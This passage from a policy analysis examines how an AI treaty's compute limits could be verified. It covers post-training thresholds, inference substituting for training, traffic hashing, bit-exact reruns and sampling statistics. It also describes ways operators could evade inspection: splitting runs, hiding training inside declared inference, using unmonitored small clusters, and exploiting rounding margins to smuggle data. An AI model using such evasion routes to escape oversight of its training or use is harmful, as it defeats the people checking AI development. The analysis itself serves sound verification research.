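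The limit is roughly equal to the compute used for the further training of R1, one of the best-known reasoning models. That training may have fallen just under or just over the limit, depending on how efficiently DeepSeek used its chips. The limit would prohibit reinforcement learning on the scale of Grok 4's, which was at least a thousand times larger. It would still allow most distillation, and it would allow someone to redirect an existing model for $200.

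Inspectors' chances of detecting a breach depend on where it happens. In a monitored data centre they would have a fair chance, provided they knew which weights the run started from, because a run of 5×10^23 FLOP from random weights could be legal with approval, while the same run on an existing model would be banned. They would also have to add up successive runs on the same weights, or a developer could avoid the ban by splitting the work into smaller runs. They would have to act quickly, because 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent of peak speed reach 10^23 FLOP in about 42 minutes.

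The draft allows people to keep 16 H100s unmonitored. These chips would need two years to reach its limit for new models but only about 73 days to reach its post-training limit, so someone could break one of the draft's main rules without being monitored.

Lowering the allowance would not help much, because small groups of chips are hard to find. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, knows of no method that could reliably find every group of about eight chips. On the draft's assumptions, a group that size would reach 10^23 FLOP in under five months. Groups that small are also useful for research. Scher cites a finding that developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could have worked out around half of the models' new techniques on fewer than eight H100s. A better fine-tuning technique would make every existing model more dangerous at once.

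The draft's limit on memory does more to protect the largest models from further training. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, which is barely enough to run a one-terabyte model, and training a model normally takes several times as much memory as running it. People with small groups of chips would mostly have to work on smaller models or use methods that change only a few of the weights. This protection is weaker than it looks, though, because small models keep improving.

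Inspectors could also test models instead of measuring training. Scher's list of 28 possible checks includes having AI systems review developers' code and testing models for unexplained gains in capability. If a declared model did much better in biology than it had six months earlier, its owner would have to show what had changed. Such tests could reveal further training of any size, including distillation, but only in models that owners let inspectors test. To detect a private copy that someone had fine-tuned on a few chips, inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, intelligence agencies or evidence of what the model had done.

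## Inference and the limits of watching training

A trained model harms nobody until someone runs it. Cyberattacks, surveillance and advice on making weapons all happen during inference, after a check on training is over. There is less need to monitor use under a treaty that bans producing fissile material for weapons, because a nuclear explosion would be obvious. But a government could use a model to read its citizens' messages for years without outsiders noticing.

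Inference can also make a model more capable without changing its weights, because a model often finds a better answer when it uses more computation on a problem. A verifier who measured the training run correctly could therefore still underestimate what the model can do.

### More computation for each answer

When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on a difficult mathematics test. The scores rose with more reinforcement learning and when the finished model used more computation on each problem. Ord asks what would happen to AI governance if developers put most of their additional compute into inference instead of pre-training.

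Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference tenfold improves performance about as much as increasing pre-training 3 to 10 times, though the gains often level off after a few such increases. The draft treaty would allow a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, but that model might therefore use 10,000 times as much inference to match one trained with 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the treaty's limit.

If an ordinary answer costs one cent, the improved answer costs $100. A company with millions of users could not pay that for every question, but a government could easily pay it for the few hundred questions it cares about most.

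Ord also expects stolen weights to lose some of their value because inference is expensive. Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and $10 billion a year to run on a large scale. A thief who wants to run it on that scale saves less than 5 per cent of the combined cost of training and the first year's use by stealing the weights. If each task takes a hundred times as much inference, the same chips can do only 1 per cent as many tasks. Ord applies similar reasoning to open-weight models, which become less attractive if users have to pay for a lot of inference.

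Ord makes an exception for thieves who need only a few good answers, for example about how to obtain a biological weapon. They can afford the extra inference, which makes more of the existing models capable enough for their purpose.

An agreement to limit training would also weaken the economic argument that weights are not worth stealing. That argument holds only if the thief could train or buy a similar model instead. If nobody is allowed to train such a model any more, the thief has no legal way to get an equivalent.

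Ord also expects inference to spread over more and smaller data centres, because it doesn't need all its chips in one place. Governments that look for frontier models by watching the largest sites would then learn less. Ord still doesn't recommend abandoning compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably continue to need a lot of training. One option is a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 FLOP for models trained to use long inference, though Ord concedes that this would make the rule less clear.

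In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the most computation a model may spend on one request and run their safety tests at that setting. This is sensible, because a test at an ordinary setting could miss a dangerous capability that users can reach by paying more. But a model acting as an agent may make hundreds of requests for one task, so a limit on each request does not limit the total. Developers also cannot enforce the limit on an open-weight model.

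Caparelli Piochi's main example is DeepSeek's R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training. This evidence is limited because the comparison cannot isolate the effect of inference. DeepSeek had changed the model's weights through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has not published o1's training compute.

### How much training inference can replace

Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument in August 2026 by combining published test results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by training compute and by how many tokens they produced during a test, then averaged the best scores in each group.

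For models from every half-year in the data, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off, although newer models could usually use more tokens before this happened. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

To estimate how much extra inference is needed to make up for less training, Ruiloba Portilla compared the number of tokens models needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that reducing training compute by a factor of 10 requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference (a factor of 25). The reported token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to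 two orders of magnitude.

Counting tokens understates how well inference can substitute for training compute, because a smaller model needs less computation per token. If developers scale weights and training data equally, a model trained with ten times the compute has about three times as many weights. The smaller model would then need only about 5 to 8 times as much inference compute to match the larger one.

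Ord's example takes three steps of this kind, from 10^24 FLOP to 10^27. At the rates above, it would require between 3,000 and 16,000 times as many tokens. This is close to Ord's figure of 10,000, as expected, since both estimates rely on Villalobos and Atkinson. Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that the smaller model's scores often level off before it catches up, which matters more than the exact number of tokens.

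OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b allow a cleaner comparison because the company released both open-weight models on the same day. Training the larger model took about nine times as much compute, and it scored higher at every setting. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from additional inference as the smaller model, but the smaller model gained more on another test. Larger models generally seemed to benefit more from additional inference on the harder tests.

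These results support keeping a training threshold but setting it lower to leave a margin. If a dangerous capability first appears in models trained with 10^25 FLOP, a limit just below 10^25 is too high, because someone could get much the same performance from a slightly smaller model by using more compute at inference.

These results do not show that a fixed amount of training permanently limits what a model can do. Many of the training compute figures are estimates, and there are few test runs for each combination of model size and token count. The models also differ in age and training method, which can affect their scores as much as compute does. Most of the tests have answers that are easy to mark.

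The data also leave out repeated attempts, where a model tries a problem many times and the user keeps the best result. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 3,000. Repeating attempts helps only if the user can recognise a correct answer, which is easy for some programming tasks and hard for a laboratory procedure.

### When inference is part of training

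Ord also considers what happens if developers use the additional inference to produce training data. The clearest success is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go from Google's DeepMind. Its model could suggest a move immediately, but the moves were better when a search program ran the model thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind had the model play 25,000 games against itself with this search, trained it to choose the better moves without searching, and repeated the process many times.

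After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Even without search, the final model played at a professional level.

Language models may not improve as far this way, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, while it is often hard to tell which of two essays or business plans is better. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen a developer use the full cycle successfully on a language model. Ruiloba Portilla finds that some of the conditions are in place, since developers are choosing smaller models and the cost of running them is falling quickly. But he cannot tell from public data whether anyone has made the cycle work.

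A developer that did could improve its best model substantially without a new pre-training run. Ord points out that outsiders might not know about the improvement, because the EU's duties apply only once a company puts a model on the market.

Ordinary reinforcement learning already mixes inference with training, because the model attempts tasks through inference before training updates its weights. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight, while training on it takes about six. Generation therefore accounts for a quarter of the computation if the developer trains on every attempt, and about three-quarters if it trains on only one in ten. Its share of the chips' time is usually larger still, because chips are less efficient when producing text one token at a time.

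A data centre that produces these attempts can look much like one that serves customers. The power-meter detector that Kimpson and colleagues tested looks for thousands of chips working in step, which chips generating text do not do. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, the verifier instead records the electrical pattern of permitted work in advance and looks for departures from it. The paper's experiments include the difficult case of training that uses spare capacity on a chip running declared inference. But even a perfect match with the pattern for inference would not show whether the answers went to customers or into a training set.

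Limits on communication between chips, like those Scher and Thiergart propose, have the same gap. They obstruct the part of reinforcement learning that updates the weights, but generating the attempts is inference and would fit within the limits. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes systems that measure how much data chips exchange and how fast, without reading it. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes adding a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen group of chips, so that the operator could not easily coordinate a larger job.

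The chips that generate attempts need new weights regularly, whereas a service for customers can use the same weights for months. For a one-terabyte model, sending each new version requires a large transfer that inspectors could notice if they were watching the cables.

### Recording and rerunning inference

Total training compute, or the share of chip time that went to training, says little about what people do with a model. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, argues that a verifier needs a record of individual pieces of work. The proposal, a working draft from June 2026, builds on the traffic-recording device in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It works roughly as follows:

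1. Splitters on the optical cables copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips, and a device from the verifier computes hashes of the copy.
2. Only the hashes leave the building. The operator keeps the data and a list of what it contains.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data, along with whatever is needed to repeat the work, to a sealed room on its own premises.
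4. Each side's computers rerun the work and check both the output and whether the work was allowed.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the room.

An optical splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together. It has no electronics to hide anything in, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. The operator also receives a copy of everything the verifier's device sends and can check that only hashes are leaving.

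Cankaya uses glass because rivals are unlikely to trust the same chip. Warhead instruments have the same problem. Researchers in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. Cankaya avoids this problem by letting each side use its own computers and checking them against each other.

The storage would be affordable. *Fingerprinting* considers a data centre with 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second. On deliberately wasteful assumptions, the operator would have to store about 1.3 million terabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre.

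Engineers have tested parts of the system. The simulation in *Fingerprinting* handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,000 times as much. *Network Traffic Hashing*, by the hardware company Amodo Design, reports that one server could hash all the traffic on a 400-gigabit link if the data came in packets of 1,500 bytes or more, but could not keep up with the smallest packets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says the company is building a pilot that combines recording and rerunning on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing has a separate test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such methods.

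A hidden training run would leave little trace in the traffic recorded on the building's outside cables as long as its results stayed inside. Inspectors would therefore still need the account of chip-hours that Scher and Thiergart propose.

Cryptographic proofs might eventually replace the sealed room. They let an operator prove that a certain model produced a certain answer without revealing the weights. But Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing methods can take hundreds of seconds per request even for models with billions of weights. They propose checking small random parts of the computation instead.

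A proof may also establish less than a verifier needs. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that a proof will still be valid if the provider chooses weights that make a nominally large model do the work of a much smaller one. A verifier who used such proofs to account for chip time could overestimate how busy the chips had been.

### Getting exactly the same answer twice

Rerunning a sample is useful only if inspectors can tell an honest result from a false one. This is difficult because chips round the result of each addition, and adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, so two honest runs of the same model may differ slightly. If inspectors accept small differences, a dishonest operator may be able to use that margin to hide other work or smuggle information out in ordinary-looking answers.

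*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that most of these differences are predictable. Cankaya ran the same models on the same inputs, using standard software on rented Nvidia chips, and compared the results. They were identical to the last bit, even on different individual chips, when the chip model, the software, the number format and the division of work among chips were all the same.

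The batch size, which is the number of requests the chip processed together, also had to match because it can change the order of the additions. It is the only one of these conditions that normally changes while a service is running, so an operator would have to record only one more number each time it ran the model on a batch.

Cankaya found one real source of randomness. Some software for models with compressed weights lets parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. The same model gave repeatable results with other software, so an agreement could require software that always adds in a fixed order.

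Cankaya then built a program that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. It reproduced results from four types of Nvidia chip, including the A100 and H100, bit for bit. Most tests covered single parts of a model, but one covered a complete pass through Qwen 3 4B, which has 4 billion weights. A verifier might therefore be able to check work without owning the same chips as the operator, and could treat any difference as a failure instead of arguing about how much difference to allow.

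This is strong evidence that exact checks are possible for inference on common software. A working inspection system is still some way off, because the largest models have hundreds of times as many weights as Qwen 3 4B and run on many chips at once. Cankaya tested only inference, so the results do not show whether inspectors could repeat a large training run exactly.

Even with exact matching, a check can fail because of a memory error or software bug rather than cheating. If inspectors did 10,000 checks a day and equipment faults spoiled one in 10,000, they would have to investigate about one false alarm a day. Cankaya warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. If the verifier excused every fault, cheats could blame the equipment. The two sides would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate failed checks.

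### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share f of the recorded work breaks the rules, and inspectors check n records at random. The chance that they find nothing wrong is

(1 − f)^n ≈ e^(−nf)

If a fraction f of the records break the rules, the chance that n random checks all miss them falls to 5 per cent when n × f is about 3. So if n checks find no violations, inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 3/n of the records break the rules, whatever the size of the data centre. *Fingerprinting* gives a similar example, in which 3,200 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record if 0.1 per cent of records are false.

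The table applies the rule to one day's output from the data centre with 100,000 chips, which produces about 17 trillion tokens a day.

| Checks with no violation | Upper bound on violations | Tokens per day within that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 170 billion |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 5 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 50 million |

Ten thousand checks are enough to show that an operator is not using a large part of the data centre for forbidden work. But they would be almost useless for finding one conversation about a biological weapon, which might take 100,000 tokens. Inspectors would have to check nearly everything to be confident of finding it.

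The rule also assumes that the record is complete and that the operator doesn't know which parts inspectors will choose until it can no longer change them. The records should be similar in size, because otherwise a small share of them could contain a large share of the work. The sample can't include work on chips that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors must also recognise the violations they see. If they recognise only half, the bound doubles to about 6/n. Inspectors can check fairly mechanically whether the operator used an approved model, by comparing hashes of the weights. Deciding whether a use was forbidden is much harder, because a question about a virus may come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Cankaya would use software for this and keep the records to recheck later with better software. Negotiators would still have to define the forbidden uses,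 and military users would probably ask for an exemption.

### Models on private computers

None of this works for a model running on somebody's own computer. The scheme needs an operator that lets a rival attach devices to its cables, keeps records of its traffic and provides a sealed room for inspections. A person at home does none of these things, and their questions to the model don't have to leave the machine. *Fingerprinting* explicitly leaves undeclared chips out of its design.

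A small private system can also do a lot of inference for a few questions. If the 16 H100s that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored each produced only 200 tokens a second, a tenth of the rate that *Fingerprinting* assumes for a large data centre, they would produce about 280 million tokens a day. That is more than 170 times what the weaker models needed to score 70 per cent on the science test, and extra tokens would stop improving the answers long before the owner ran out of them.

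To monitor private inference, governments would have to put equipment in homes and offices or require people's computers to report their activity. They would mostly collect information about people using AI legally, including medical and political questions those people might not want anyone to see. Shavit considered this kind of policing ethically unacceptable, so Shavit's design does not monitor private inference.

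This division is reasonable for models that haven't been trained yet, since nobody can download weights that don't exist. It offers no protection against open-weight models that people have already downloaded, and those people can use any new method of getting better answers from the same weights.
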